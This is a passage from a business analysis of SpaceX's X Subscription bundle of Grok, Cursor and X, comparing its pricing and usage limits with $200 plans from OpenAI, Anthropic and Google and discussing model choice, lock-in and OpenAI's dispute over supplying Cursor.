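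SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) covers the third quarter, which ended on 30 September, so none of this revenue came from The X Subscription. Fourth-quarter revenue will also be hard to interpret, because SpaceX will own Cursor for all 92 days of that quarter, compared with only 48 days of the third. At the same daily rate, Cursor's contribution would rise from $608 million to about $1.17 billion without any new customers, so an increase of that size would not be evidence that bundling works.

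Renting out chips also affects what a subscription costs SpaceX. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, a subscriber who runs agents on them costs SpaceX little more than the electricity. If Anthropic would pay to use the same chips, the cost includes the rent SpaceX gives up. Cory Johnson, a strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, argued in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) that SpaceX has computing capacity to rent out because Grok has not impressed customers. He thinks renting it out brings in money now but is a worse long-term business than owning a great model.

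SpaceX is still adding capacity quickly. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told analysts on the 20 October earnings call that capital spending would reach $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). That spending covers rockets and satellites as well as AI. At that rate, the company would spend $58 million every three or four hours.

### Why X could still work

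One advantage of selling through X is that about 6.3 million people already pay for X or Grok, so they have an account and a payment method on file. They can switch to the new plan in their billing settings. *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* (Smith, 2026) describes the company's aim as a single charge for a customer's coding tool, chatbot and social media account. Someone who already pays $8 for a checkmark can try Cursor on the Plus tier at no extra cost, though they have to choose to switch.

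People also open X often, and Grok has its own tab there, so SpaceXSI gets repeated chances to interest them. At least 433 million monthly users did not use Grok in March.

Reaching them is also cheap. X earned about $1.8 billion from advertising in 2025, or around $3.30 per monthly user. If it gave a tenth of its advertising space to Grok and Cursor, it would lose about $180 million a year, assuming advertisers would otherwise have filled that space at average prices. Half a million new Premium subscribers, fewer than one in a thousand of the people who use X or Grok each month, would bring in the same amount before computing costs.

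Because X earns little advertising revenue per user, it also gives up little by showing subscribers fewer ads. Subscribers probably use X more than most users, but even one who saw twenty times as many ads as the average user would bring in only about $66 a year from advertisers, compared with $96 from the cheapest paid tier.

Kyle Poyar, a former partner at the venture capital firm OpenView, told Osmonbekov that free use matters because AI companies increasingly treat the computing it consumes as a marketing expense in place of advertising. Poyar thinks this is working for Anthropic, whose free version leads people to depend on it for work, but he is less sure about xAI.

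### Why its users may not buy

Lack of exposure does not seem to have been Grok's main problem. By March, 117 million people a month were using it, and around 98% of them were not paying for SuperGrok. More promotion on X would get more people to try Grok, but those who have not yet tried it are presumably less interested than those who tried it unprompted, and may convert at a lower rate than 1.6%.

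The analysts whom Osmonbekov interviewed blamed the product. Keith Snyder of the Center for Financial Research and Analysis thought that Grok was less sophisticated than its main competitors, so customers had little reason to choose it. Evan Bailyn, whose company First Page Sage publishes data on conversion rates, called Grok a "nice to have" on top of X. Poyar worried that people who do not use Grok for something valuable every week, or preferably every day, will probably never pay. All three spoke in June, and the Grok models released since then are aimed mainly at the kind of work that people pay for. If quality was the obstacle, better models could raise conversion regardless of how the plan is structured, which would make it hard to tell how much of the increase was due to the bundle.

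Cursor's potential sales through X are hard to estimate because SpaceX has not published how many of X's users write software. If 2% of the 550 million do, that is 11 million people, and selling the Premium tier to one in twenty of them would bring in about $198 million a year. If 10% do, the same success rate would bring in almost $1 billion. Many of those programmers may already use Cursor or a competing tool, so some of the sales would not be new. Cursor also reached its present size without help from X. Programmers evidently know how to find it, so X can add less than it would for an obscure product.

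X's reputation may limit the channel as well. Advertisers still spend far less there than they did before Musk bought it, and Social Media Today reports that some critics believe bots and political influence campaigns dominate the network. People who avoid X for these reasons don't see offers made there, and some may not want a coding tool that comes with an X account.

Advertisers' attitudes may be improving. Advertising revenue fell by $100 million in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, which SpaceX put down to rebuilding its advertising system. It reached $538 million in the third quarter, about a fifth more than the quarterly average for 2025. But companies that return to advertising on X want to reach its users, and are not necessarily any more willing to buy tools for their programmers from its owner.

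## The $200 plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Ultra, the top tier of The X Subscription, costs $200 a month, and so do plans from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three rivals changed their terms in 2026. OpenAI went furthest, announcing a large cut to its $200 plan in September and cancelling it a month later.

### ChatGPT Pro

OpenAI sells ChatGPT Pro in three versions, Pro 100, Pro 200 and Pro 500, each named for its monthly price in dollars. All three include OpenAI's Pro models, image creation, a research tool and Codex, its coding agent, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The more expensive versions allow more usage and, in some cases, more speed. Pro 200 subscribers can run one model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in Ultrafast mode in Codex. Pro 500 adds Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, where it uses up the allowance at eight times the standard rate.

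Codex shares its allowance with ChatGPT Work, another agent product, and with ChatGPT's tools for Excel and PowerPoint. The allowance refills weekly, and subscribers who run out can buy credits. The $20 Plus plan also has a five-hour limit, but OpenAI lists only a weekly one for Pro. Messages to the GPT-6 Pro model have a separate weekly limit. In most countries, the Pro plan also includes dots, which are always-on agents that resemble Grok Bot. Pro offers almost nothing outside AI.

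On 29 September, OpenAI launched Pro 500 and said that it would halve the Work and Codex usage in Pro 200 from 30 October (Constantin, 2026, *'A new renaissance of creativity'*). New subscribers got the smaller allowance at once. The September version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* attributed the cut to "our increasingly efficient models". On the day the cut was due to reach existing subscribers, OpenAI gave in to their complaints and announced that it was doubling the limits on all three Pro plans instead (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*).

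That announcement was less generous to Pro 200 subscribers than it sounds, because only the smaller allowance doubled. New subscribers now get what existing ones already had, so someone who had been paying $200 since the summer gained nothing. Someone paying $100 now gets twice as much.

### Claude Ultra

On 30 October, Anthropic renamed its $200 plan from Max 20x to Ultra and its $100 plan from Max 5x to Max. Prices and weekly allowances stayed the same, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Both plans include the Claude models and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and using it counts toward the same limits as chat.

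Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* says that a Max subscriber gets five times the usage of the $20 Pro plan, both in any five hours and over a week. Ultra gives ten times Pro's weekly usage and has no five-hour limit once Anthropic verifies the account, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制*. To prevent fraud, Anthropic verifies accounts automatically, using signs such as payment history. Fable, the most powerful Claude model on general sale, has its own weekly cap on both plans.

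If the weekly allowance did not change with the name, Max 20x subscribers were already getting only ten times Pro's weekly usage. The "20x" presumably described the five-hour limit. That could benefit a subscriber who worked in short bursts, but one who used Claude heavily all week would reach the weekly limit at ten times Pro's usage.

Since October, Ultra subscribers have also been able to claim $200 of API credit a month, and Max subscribers $100. 凤凰网's *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026) reported that the credit pays for Claude models in a developer's own software and in outside tools that accept a Claude API key, but not for interactive work in Claude Code. At the list price of Opus 5.5, one of the larger Claude models, $200 buys 10 million output tokens. A developer who would have spent that much on the API anyway gets the rest of the plan free. SpaceXSI, by contrast, charges subscribers separately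 for all API use.

### Google AI Ultra

Google AI Ultra also comes in a $100 version, labeled 5x, and a $200 version, labeled 20x. Google cut the price of the larger one from $250 without removing features, according to Tom's Guide's *Google’s new $100 AI Ultra plan just changed the AI race*. For programming, the plan offers the Gemini 4 Argon model in Antigravity, Google's platform for coding with agents, and a second coding agent named Jules. It also includes $40 a month in credit for Google's cloud services.

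Google's plan is the closest parallel to The X Subscription because much of it has little to do with AI. Subscribers get at least 20 terabytes of storage, YouTube without ads in some countries, and premium versions of Google's health and smart-home services. Google values the smart-home service alone at $20 a month. Subscribers can share some of the benefits with up to five family members. Like SpaceXSI, Google sells AI together with an ad-free version of a network it owns, and gives up some advertising revenue to do so.

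Google now measures usage by the computing each request takes. It originally promised Ultra subscribers an Antigravity quota that refilled every five hours, with "No weekly rate limit". One subscriber then found that Antigravity's Claude models would be unavailable for two days, and asked in a forum thread, *Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*. Google changed the wording to "Highest weekly rate limits". The quota also covered some use of a competitor's models, which SpaceXSI's usage pool generally does not.

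### What the published numbers can tell a buyer

| | SpaceXSI Ultra | ChatGPT Pro 200 | Claude Ultra | Google AI Ultra 20x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $200 a month or $2,000 a year | $200 a month | $200 a month | $200 a month |
| Main models | Grok | GPT-6 | Claude | Gemini |
| Coding agent | Cursor | Codex | Claude Code | Antigravity, Jules |
| Stated usage | 50 times the $8 plan | 20 times the $20 plan | 10 times the $20 plan, per week | 20 times the $20 plan |
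| Main limit | Weekly | Weekly | Weekly, with a separate cap for Fable | Five-hourly and weekly in Antigravity |
| Beyond the limit | Prepaid credit | Credits | Credits | Credits |
| Developer credit | None | None listed | $200 a month | $40 a month |
| Outside AI | Paid features of X; cashback and interest | Almost nothing | Nothing | Storage, YouTube, home and health services |

The multiples can be used to compare plans from the same company. They do not show whether SpaceXSI's 50 is more than OpenAI's 20, because each company counts from its own cheaper plan and none states how much work that plan covers. Anthropic and OpenAI also set separate limits on their strongest models, Fable and GPT-6 Pro, so the advertised multiple may not apply to the model a subscriber most wants.

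Even an absolute number would be hard to use. In April, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's Codex page listed a limit of 20 to 100 messages every five hours for Plus subscribers using GPT-5.4, then the main model. The range is wide because a question about one line of code takes far less computing than a request to reorganise a whole program.

Measurements by users partly get around this. FinOps LLM, a company that advises on AI spending, recorded 27 weekly Codex allowances for *How much Codex does ChatGPT Pro include?* (2026). With every request, Codex logs the percentage of the allowance used so far. The company added up what the requests would have cost at API list prices, divided the total by the percentage points they had used and multiplied by 100. The median for a full week on the $20 Plus plan was $67.

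Twenty times that is $1,340 a week, or about $5,800 a month, for a $200 plan. FinOps LLM cautions that this holds only if the weekly limit rises by the same factor as the five-hour one. On Anthropic's old Max 20x plan it did not, and if OpenAI's "20x" had worked the same way, the figure would be $670 a week.

The equivalent estimate for SpaceXSI is very rough. If the Plus tier covers about 360 million tokens a month, as one Cursor user's measurements suggest, Ultra covers about 18 billion. At $0.30 per million tokens, the reduced rate for repeated input to Grok 4.5, that is worth $5,400. The two estimates are probably close by coincidence, since the second depends on one person's count and a promise about doubling it. Equal dollar values also don't mean equal usage, because a million output tokens cost $6 with Grok 4.7 and $20 with Claude Opus 5.5. But both estimates are so far above $200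 that a subscriber who uses the whole allowance of either plan is almost certainly paying much less than the API would charge.

### From the entry plan to the top

Comparing price with usage at each step avoids the problem of different units. The table starts from the $20 plan for the three rivals, although OpenAI and Google also sell cheaper plans.

| Starting plan | $100 plan: price and usage | $200 plan: price and usage | Extra usage from doubling $100 to $200 |
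|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXSI Plus, $8 | 12.5 times the price, 15 times the usage | 25 times the price, 50 times the usage | 3.3 times |
| ChatGPT Plus, $20 | 5 times the price, 10 times the usage | 10 times the price, 20 times the usage | 2 times |
| Claude Pro, $20 | 5 times the price, 5 times the usage | 10 times the price, 10 times the usage | 2 times |
| Google AI Pro, $20 | 5 times the price, 5 times the usage | 10 times the price, 20 times the usage | 4 times |

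OpenAI does not publish the figure of 10 for its $100 plan. Earlier in the year, it described the $100 plan as giving five times the usage of Plus and the $200 plan as giving twenty times. In October it doubled the usage of the $100 plan, left Plus unchanged and returned the $200 plan to its old level, so the two plans give 10 and 20 times the usage of Plus.

Anthropic offers no volume discount on weekly usage. Its Ultra subscribers pay ten times as much as Pro subscribers for ten times the usage. Ultra's extra benefits are the API credit and no five-hour limits. The other three companies all give about twice as much usage per dollar on their $200 plans as on their starting plans.

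The companies differ in where the discount begins. OpenAI now gives subscribers the full discount at $100, so they would pay $200 only if they need more usage or want Ultrafast. Google and SpaceXSI save most or all of the discount for the $200 plan. SpaceXSI's steep discount on its top plan is therefore not unusual, and Google's is steeper.

The result for SpaceXSI is similar when Ultra is compared with the $30 Premium tier, which is closer in price to the rivals' $20 plans. Ultra costs 6.7 times as much as Premium and gives 12.5 times the usage.

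### Why agents strain a flat fee

With a flat fee, light users subsidize heavy ones. Suppose ten subscribers each pay $200 a month. Nine use $60 of computing and the tenth uses $800. The seller takes in $2,000, spends $1,340 and keeps $660.

Now the tenth subscriber sets up an agent that works through the night, and the cost of serving that person rises to $3,000. The seller spends $3,540 and loses $1,540. It would need to charge everyone $354 to break even. If three of the light users find that too expensive and leave, the remaining seven cost $3,360 to serve, and the fee has to rise to $480. Economists call this adverse selection, because each price rise drives away the customers who were cheapest to serve.

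Ordinary chat kept the problem small because people can only type so much. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* points out that a person might send an AI model dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can make thousands of requests, run tests continuously and call other models.

Spending by businesses that pay by the token gives some idea of how much usage varies. According to Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, companies that use Claude Code spend an average of $150 to $250 per developer a month. The average is about $13 per developer on days when they use it, and 90% of developers stay below $30. A developer who spent $30 on each of 20 working days would spend $600 a month. At list prices, the average developer's usage in these companies thus costs about as much as the Ultra fee, and a cheaper subscription would probably cover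 it. People who buy Ultra are likely to use much more than the average developer.

Cursor ran into this problem long before SpaceX bought it. Until June 2025, its $20 plan allowed 500 requests a month to other companies' models. It then switched to an allowance based on computing use, and Willison (2025) noted in *Cursor* that the change confused many customers. The company explained that newer models could use many more tokens on a long task, so the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. The number of requests was therefore no longer a good measure of what a customer cost.

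In May 2026, Anthropic dealt with the heaviest use directly. It restored support for outside agent tools, such as OpenClaw, on its paid plans, but made them draw on a separate monthly credit so that they could no longer use up the main allowance. Anthropic argued that this suited the way most subscribers use Claude. When Noah Zweben, a product manager for Claude Code, posted about the change on X, many people replied angrily. Some said they were switching to Codex, though the replies are poor evidence of how many people cancelled.

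OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the opportunity to offer new business customers two free months of Codex. Axios thought the contrast would not last, because all the companies face the same costs and would have to move away from unlimited use. It believed Anthropic had acted first because Anthropic was the favourite of programmers who use agents heavily and lacked the computing power to serve them all.

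Later events supported part of that prediction. OpenAI tried to halve its $200 allowance four months later, and by November all four companies had weekly limits on their $200 plans. But the limits also became looser. Anthropic introduced a temporary 50% increase in the weekly allowance for Claude Code from 13 May, and made a 25% increase permanent from 14 September, as Saini (2026) reported in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*. OpenAI found that it could not reduce usage for customers who could switch to a competitor. Competition seems to have kept allowances high even where costs gave companies a reason to reduce them.

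On 6 May Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits, using computing capacity it had rented at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. The deal covered more than 220,000 chips, according to Wombatech's *Claude Code Usage Limits (2026)* (2026). SpaceX is therefore earning rent from capacity that makes a competitor's subscription more attractive.

The X Subscription limits SpaceXSI's spending on agents in a similar way. The weekly pool caps what SpaceXSI spends on an agent running on Grok, and the subscriber pays for an agent running on Claude.

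### A better model or more products

OpenAI and Anthropic charge $200 mainly for their models and agents. Google and SpaceXSI also include other products, and SpaceXSI promises the whole bundle for "roughly what a comparable standalone plan for one of those products used to cost".

Extra products matter most on the cheaper plans. The $20 Google AI Pro plan includes 5 terabytes of storage, a version of YouTube with fewer ads and a smart-home service. According to TechCabal's *Google’s new AI subscription plans explained*, someone who already pays Google $9.99 for 2 terabytes gets the AI features for about $10 more. SpaceXSI's $8 tier is an even better offer for X Premium subscribers, and neither group needs a strong desire for an AI subscription to accept.

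The extras matter less at $200. An X subscriber gets the same social features for $30, and a Google customer can get most of the non-AI services, in smaller amounts, for $20. The higher price mainly buys more AI use, so whether it is worth paying depends on the quality of the AI. A programmer whose time is worth $60 an hour recovers the fee by saving three hours and twenty minutes a month. If one company's agent saves that programmer four more hours a month than another's, the difference is worth $240, which a checkmark or some extra storage seems unlikely to match.

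Customers' choices so far fit this reasoning. Anthropic offers no volume discount and nothing outside AI, and was among the strictest about limits, yet Axios described it as the top choice of programmers who rely most on agents. A generous allowance is of little use to someone who prefers a different model. However, the June figures that put Anthropic far ahead of xAI among businesses predate Grok 4.5 and SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a tool that programmers had already chosen for themselves.

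A company can lose its lead in model quality within months, and monthly subscribers can then switch to the new leader. A bundle is supposed to give them a reason to stay. Google can compete on both model quality and a bundle, because it has its own models and services that people used long before AI chatbots existed. SpaceXSI is attempting the same thing with a smaller social network and a chatbot that far fewer businesses have adopted.

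The choice is clearest for a programmer who prefers Claude. On SpaceXSI's Ultra tier, using $200 of Claude in Cursor brings the monthly bill to $400. Anthropic's Ultra plan costs $200 a month and includes a large Claude Code allowance and $200 of API credit. That credit can probably also pay for Claude in Cursor, since Cursor lets subscribers connect their own accounts with other AI companies. Claude Ultra and SpaceXSI's Premium tier together cost $230 a month.

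## Cursor in the bundle: choice of models and lock-in

Cursor became popular partly because programmers could use different companies' models, such as Claude for one task and GPT for the next, without leaving the editor. SpaceX now sells the tool in a plan built around its own models. Customers can still choose other models, but the plan changes how much each option costs.

### A reseller whose suppliers became rivals

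Before the purchase, Cursor relied heavily on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which it resold as part of a monthly subscription. Anthropic began competing with Cursor, its own customer, when it launched Claude Code in February 2025. According to Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, an analysis from the research company Sacra, Claude Code overtook Cursor in revenue late that year. OpenAI pushed its own agent, Codex, in response. Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority.

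Cursor was also losing money on what it sold. The Information reported that its gross margin was −23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, meaning that it spent $123 in direct costs to serve customers for every $100 they paid. The margin had turned positive by the time of that report, in the spring.

The losses came mainly from individual subscribers. Newcomer, a newsletter about startups, traced the biggest ones to a group of developers who used their subscriptions so heavily that Cursor ran up large bills with Anthropic. Business customers paid partly by the seat and partly by use, so the cost of serving them was less of a problem. devtake, relaying a TechCrunch report, described the same split shortly before the SpaceX deal, with positive margins on enterprise sales and negative margins on individual plans.

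Ding's *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption* gives a different account, citing people close to the company. They said that Cursor made a small gross profit for at least its first year of reselling models, and that the losses began after Claude Code had undercut the API for a year. Anthropic charged subscribers much less for Claude than it charged developers who paid by the token, including Cursor, which had to compete with the subscription. If Anthropic sells a programmer $100 of monthly Claude usage, measured at API prices, for $20, Cursor can match that price at a loss of $80 or charge more and risk losing the customer.

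The two accounts are compatible. Heavy users cause losses only if the flat price is too low to cover their usage, and competition from Claude Code made it hard for Cursor to raise its price. However, both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

Cursor had already tried to pass on these costs in June 2025, when it began charging customers for anything beyond $20 of included use. Under the old request limit, customers had lost access when they ran out, so the large bills surprised many. In July, Cursor offered refunds for unexpected use between 16 June and 4 July. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, suspected that Cursor had been losing money on skilled users who packed a lot of work into each request. He thought the change might mark the end of AI use subsidised by venture capital.

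The X Subscription goes further and charges for all use of third-party models that a subscriber selects. It takes the money from prepaid credit, so a surprise bill is less likely.

### Why SpaceX paid $60 billion

Tunguz (2026), a venture investor's analysis of the April agreement, argues that a company needs computing power, models and distribution to succeed in AI coding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all three. Cursor had distribution but depended on competitors for models. xAI had computing power and models but had lost most of its users on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one account. Its models processed nearly 6 trillion tokens a week there in November 2025 and 0.6 trillion by April 2026.

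Cursor could supply customers at once. It had more than a million daily users in April, according to PitchBook (2026), a financial data company. It could also supply training data. Asplund points to Cursor's record of developers' edits and completions, which xAI needed to build a competitive coding model. Whether a programmer accepts, rewrites or deletes a suggestion helps show which code was useful. A model maker without a popular coding tool has far fewer such examples.

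The companies started using these advantages before the purchase closed. In June, SpaceX said that its AI unit had been training a model jointly with Cursor for several months (Fortune, 2026). The resulting model, Grok 4.5, appeared in Cursor in July, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026).

Cursor's customers could also provide demand for Grok. Most of the money goes to Anthropic when a subscriber uses Claude, whereas SpaceX keeps the money and pays for the computing when the subscriber uses Grok. If Grok can do the work, moving requests to it could solve the margin problem Cursor had as a reseller.

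SpaceX was also buying staff. In *SpaceX*, Morningstar expected the deal to bring in a team that could quickly improve Grok for coding. SpaceX's accounts record a purchase price of $42.5 billion and another $23.4 billion in share awards that depend on employees' future service, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). These figures support Morningstar's view, since more than a third of the combined $65.9 billion depends on employees staying.

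PitchBook calculated in April that the $60 billion price was 30 times Cursor's annualized revenue. By June, revenue had roughly doubled, and Asplund put the multiple at 15. SpaceX paid in shares, which had also risen, so the $60 billion price equaled a little over 2% of SpaceX's market value in June, down from about 5% in April. Morningstar considered the deal roughly neutral for shareholders and lowered its estimate of SpaceX's value per share from $63 to $62.

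PitchBook described the purchase as a bet that computing power was the limit on a product's success. xAI's record is a reason to doubt this, since the company had some of the world's largest data centres and still fell behind in coding. Martin Peers argued in The Information that Musk was considering the deal mainly because xAI could not catch up by itself. Musk had recently said that xAI was not "built right first time around". Cursor may have had the right people and data but too few chips, in which case the combination could work even though xAI's chips alone had not been enough.

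### How the plan favours Grok

The usage pool covers Grok, but requests to other companies' models, such as Claude, cost extra from the first request. Suppose a programmer on the $30 Premium tier gives an agent 50 jobs a month, each requiring 100,000 tokens of output. At API list prices, those 5 million tokens would cost $100 with Claude Opus 5.5 ($20 per million) and $30 with Grok 4.7 ($6 per million).

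| Model | Value of the output at list price | Extra charge on Premium | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | $30 | $0, while the allowance lasts | $30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $100 | $100 | $130 |

At list prices, the programmer would save $70 by choosing Grok. On the Premium tier they would save $100, because they have already paid for Grok. The actual savings would be larger, since the table leaves out input tokens, which also add to the Claude bill.

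This may not change a professional's choice much. Each job costs $2 more with Claude, so if the programmer's time is worth $60 an hour, Claude is the better buy whenever it saves more than two minutes per job. Even if input tokens tripled the charge, Claude would need to save only six minutes. The price difference matters more to students and hobbyists, and for routine jobs that both models do well.

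The prepaid allowance is therefore only as useful as Grok, and Musk has openly acknowledged Grok's limits. In August, The Information ran a story headlined "Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor: Grok Is Falling Behind". According to International Business Times UK, Musk said on 10 November 2026 that Grok 4.8, then unreleased, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

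His admission is fairly strong evidence, because he had a clear commercial interest in saying the opposite. His prediction is much weaker evidence, because it concerned a product he had yet to sell and a competitor that will keep improving. The fall in xAI's traffic on OpenRouter also suggests that developers preferred other models, although traffic depends on price as well as quality. That fall came before the release of Grok 4.5, the first model that xAI trained with Cursor.

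SpaceXSI may have designed the billing to cover its costs rather than to trap customers. It has to pay Anthropic for every Claude request, and Cursor's largest losses had come from subscribers who used Claude heavily on its flat-price plans. A seller with no interest in promoting its own models might well charge separately for Claude too. But the rule helps Grok whatever the motive, and that gives SpaceXSI less reason to restore the old allowance for third-party models.

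### The dispute over OpenAI's models

Cursor's suppliers can also limit the choice of models. On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor. It proposed a cutoff date of 12 November, giving the longest notice its contract allowed. Until then, it would not provide new models, including the forthcoming Astra.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* said OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service. It cited Twitter's breach of a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. OpenAI also had limited time to decide, because its contract let it cancel only within a certain period after Cursor changed owners.

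According to the market research company IDC (2026), a coding tool makes this worry more serious because it produces large amounts of a model's output as part of structured work. This is especially risky for the model's supplier if the tool's owner has a competing model. A step-by-step record of how GPT solved thousands of programming problems could be very useful for training Grok. IDC also thought the cutoff would strengthen Codex against its competitors, so OpenAI had a commercial motive besides the one it gave.

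Musk responded, "I couldn't care less", according to a news report carried by Euronext. He called OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, untrustworthy and again accused them of stealing a nonprofit. Earlier in the year, a jury had rejected his lawsuit over this because he had filed it too late.

Cursor's managers had more reason to care. Michael Truell, who co-founded Cursor and now runs AI software at SpaceXSI, told customers that the company was "continuing to double down" on model choice, Ehsan reports. Cursor said that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of its user traffic. That made the direct loss bearable, but losing Anthropic's models too would presumably have been much worse.

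Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own API accounts. IDC noted that this would give OpenAI a direct contract with each developer, making it easier to find out who had broken its rules. But Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that some of Cursor's most convenient features depend on access that goes through Cursor itself, so connecting a personal account would not have restored them.

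SpaceXSI launched The X Subscription on 12 October, exactly a month before the proposed cutoff of OpenAI models to Cursor. A year of the Premium tier cost $300 that day, but buyers would have those models in Cursor for only the first month if the cutoff went ahead.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended access instead of ending it. The extension had no announced end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). On 2 December, two days after SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build, the companies announced a new agreement. It keeps OpenAI's models in the tool and adds the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026).

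OpenAI said that the agreement strengthens protections on the use of its models and their output, and that technical progress by both teams made it possible. These protections at least address the objection it raised in August. OpenAI also said the deal would bring Astra to more developers and businesses, so it gains sales as well.

Customers now have more OpenAI models than they had before the dispute, but for three months they had no control over the decision, and SpaceX had little. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is both a supplier and a competitor, but it also rents a lot of computing capacity from SpaceX. That may make it more reluctant to start a dispute.

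### What could hold a subscriber in place

Lock-in occurs when switching is so expensive or inconvenient that customers stay with a supplier they would otherwise leave. In this plan, it could come from prepaid use, a combined account, a programmer's project settings and history, or X's paid features.

**Prepaid use** gives monthly subscribers little reason to stay. It encourages them to use Grok until the month ends, but they lose nothing of value by leaving then, since the allowance expires every week anyway. Paying for a year is a bigger commitment. A year of the Premium tier costs the same as ten monthly payments, so it saves money only for someone who stays longer than ten months. Musk expects the ranking of the best models to change in two or three months, and a subscriber who agrees with him has a good reason to pay monthly. Unspent credit for third-party models also gives subscribers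 only a small reason to stay, although it lasts a year.

A combined account makes it easier to use the products together. SpaceXSI linked to a page for combining accounts in its launch announcement but did not say there whether customers could separate them later. This might matter to someone who loses access to X, for example because of a suspension or a stolen password, and needs to keep working in Cursor. There is no evidence so far that this has happened to anyone. However, customers who give up an older plan cannot return to it.

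**Project settings and history** are probably the strongest tie for programmers. Popular AI lists prompts, project rules, tools, tests, memory and agent workflows among the things that may stop working if they depend on one platform. Project rules are easy to move because they are mostly written instructions, such as which tests an agent must run before it finishes, and a programmer can copy them into another tool. A long conversation in which an agent has become familiar with a large program is harder to replace. A company that has connected Cursor to its team chat and code review would also have to set up those connections again if it switched tools.

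SpaceXSI is trying to make switching easier for people who move to its own tools. 凤凰网 reports that the terminal version of Grok Build can import settings from Claude Code and continue sessions started in Claude Code or Codex. This doesn't make it easier to leave Grok Build, but it shows that a competitor can make such a transfer possible, and Anthropic and OpenAI have the same incentive to build importers. If they do, saved settings and sessions will be less of a reason to stay with any of these tools.

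The paid features of X are a reason to stay on Premium only for people who want them, and the $8 Plus tier limits what those people would lose by leaving. A Premium subscriber who wants to use Codex instead of Cursor can move down to Plus and buy the $20 ChatGPT plan. Together these cost $28 a month, $2 less than Premium. The subscriber would keep the checkmark and the creator tools, but would see more ads on X and have a smaller Grok allowance.

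### One $200 plan or two

The high price of a top plan may discourage switching even without these ties. Willison argued in 2025 that professional programmers might justify one $200 subscription but most could not justify two, so they would be less likely to try alternatives once they had chosen one. He was writing about Cursor's old Ultra plan and Claude Code, more than a year before the bundle existed.

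His argument applies to SpaceXSI's Ultra tier, but it would apply just as well if the tier did not include X, and it applies equally to SpaceXSI's competitors. Someone who already pays $200 for Claude is unlikely to pay another $200 for Grok and Cursor, so this lock-in protects whichever company wins the customer first. Among programmers who work mainly through agents, that company has often been Anthropic.

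An Ultra subscriber can test Claude or GPT in Cursor without a second subscription, but pays list price for using them. The model companies' own plans are far cheaper for heavy use. By one estimate, a $200 ChatGPT plan covers about $5,800 of Codex use a month at list prices. A programmer who comes to prefer GPT for most work will therefore save money by moving to Codex, as Ding's account of Claude Code would suggest.

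Adding the $30 Premium tier to a competitor's $200 plan is easier to justify, and the subscriber can drop either one later. SpaceXSI may sell many such subscriptions, but they would do little to keep customers away from its competitors.

### Evidence and prediction

Commentators have mostly discussed what the bundle might do. Three days after the launch, Smith described a single bill for DevOps.com, which SpaceX is aiming for but has not yet achieved. Ehsan suggests that the Grok name itself may look like lock-in to developers who chose Cursor for its neutrality. This is plausible, but he cites no developers who left because of it.

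In its report on the launch, TechCrunch said that the newest Grok models start at the $30 tier and that nobody has to switch, according to *What The X Subscription bundle means for developers* (Owen, 2026). Owen advised people to keep their current plans until they could see exactly what a new tier included. This advice is sensible, especially because some early descriptions were unreliable. For example, Owen listed the Grok API as part of the plan, although SpaceXSI bills for it separately, and according to Cursor's documentation, Plus subscribers get limited use of Grok 4.7.

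The best reply to the critics is that existing customers can keep their old plans and everyone on Premium or above can still use third-party models, so SpaceXSI has not forced its customers onto Grok. The terms are less reassuring about the future. The old plans are closed to new customers, so the share of people on them can only shrink, and the OpenAI dispute showed how quickly the choice of models can come into doubt.

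Developers' past behavior suggests that they are hard to lock in. On OpenRouter, where changing models takes almost no effort, xAI lost 90% of its traffic in about five months. Cursor's customers had more to move, including settings and habits that some had built up over years, yet Claude Code overtook Cursor in revenue within a year of launching. Both cases predate the bundle, and because some of Claude Code's growth came from new customers, it doesn't show how many people left Cursor.

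Ehsan proposes SpaceX's fourth-quarter results as a test, and thinks rising AI revenue and continued access to OpenAI's models would strengthen the case for the purchase. That access is secure for now. But revenue will be a poor measure of lock-in, because most of the AI unit's growth has come from renting out data centres, and because customers pay the same whether they stay by choice or because leaving is difficult. A better measure would be how many subscribers who mostly use Claude or GPT in the tool renew their plan, and whether they still do so when a competitor releases a better model. SpaceX has not published those figures.

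## Product names and customer confusion

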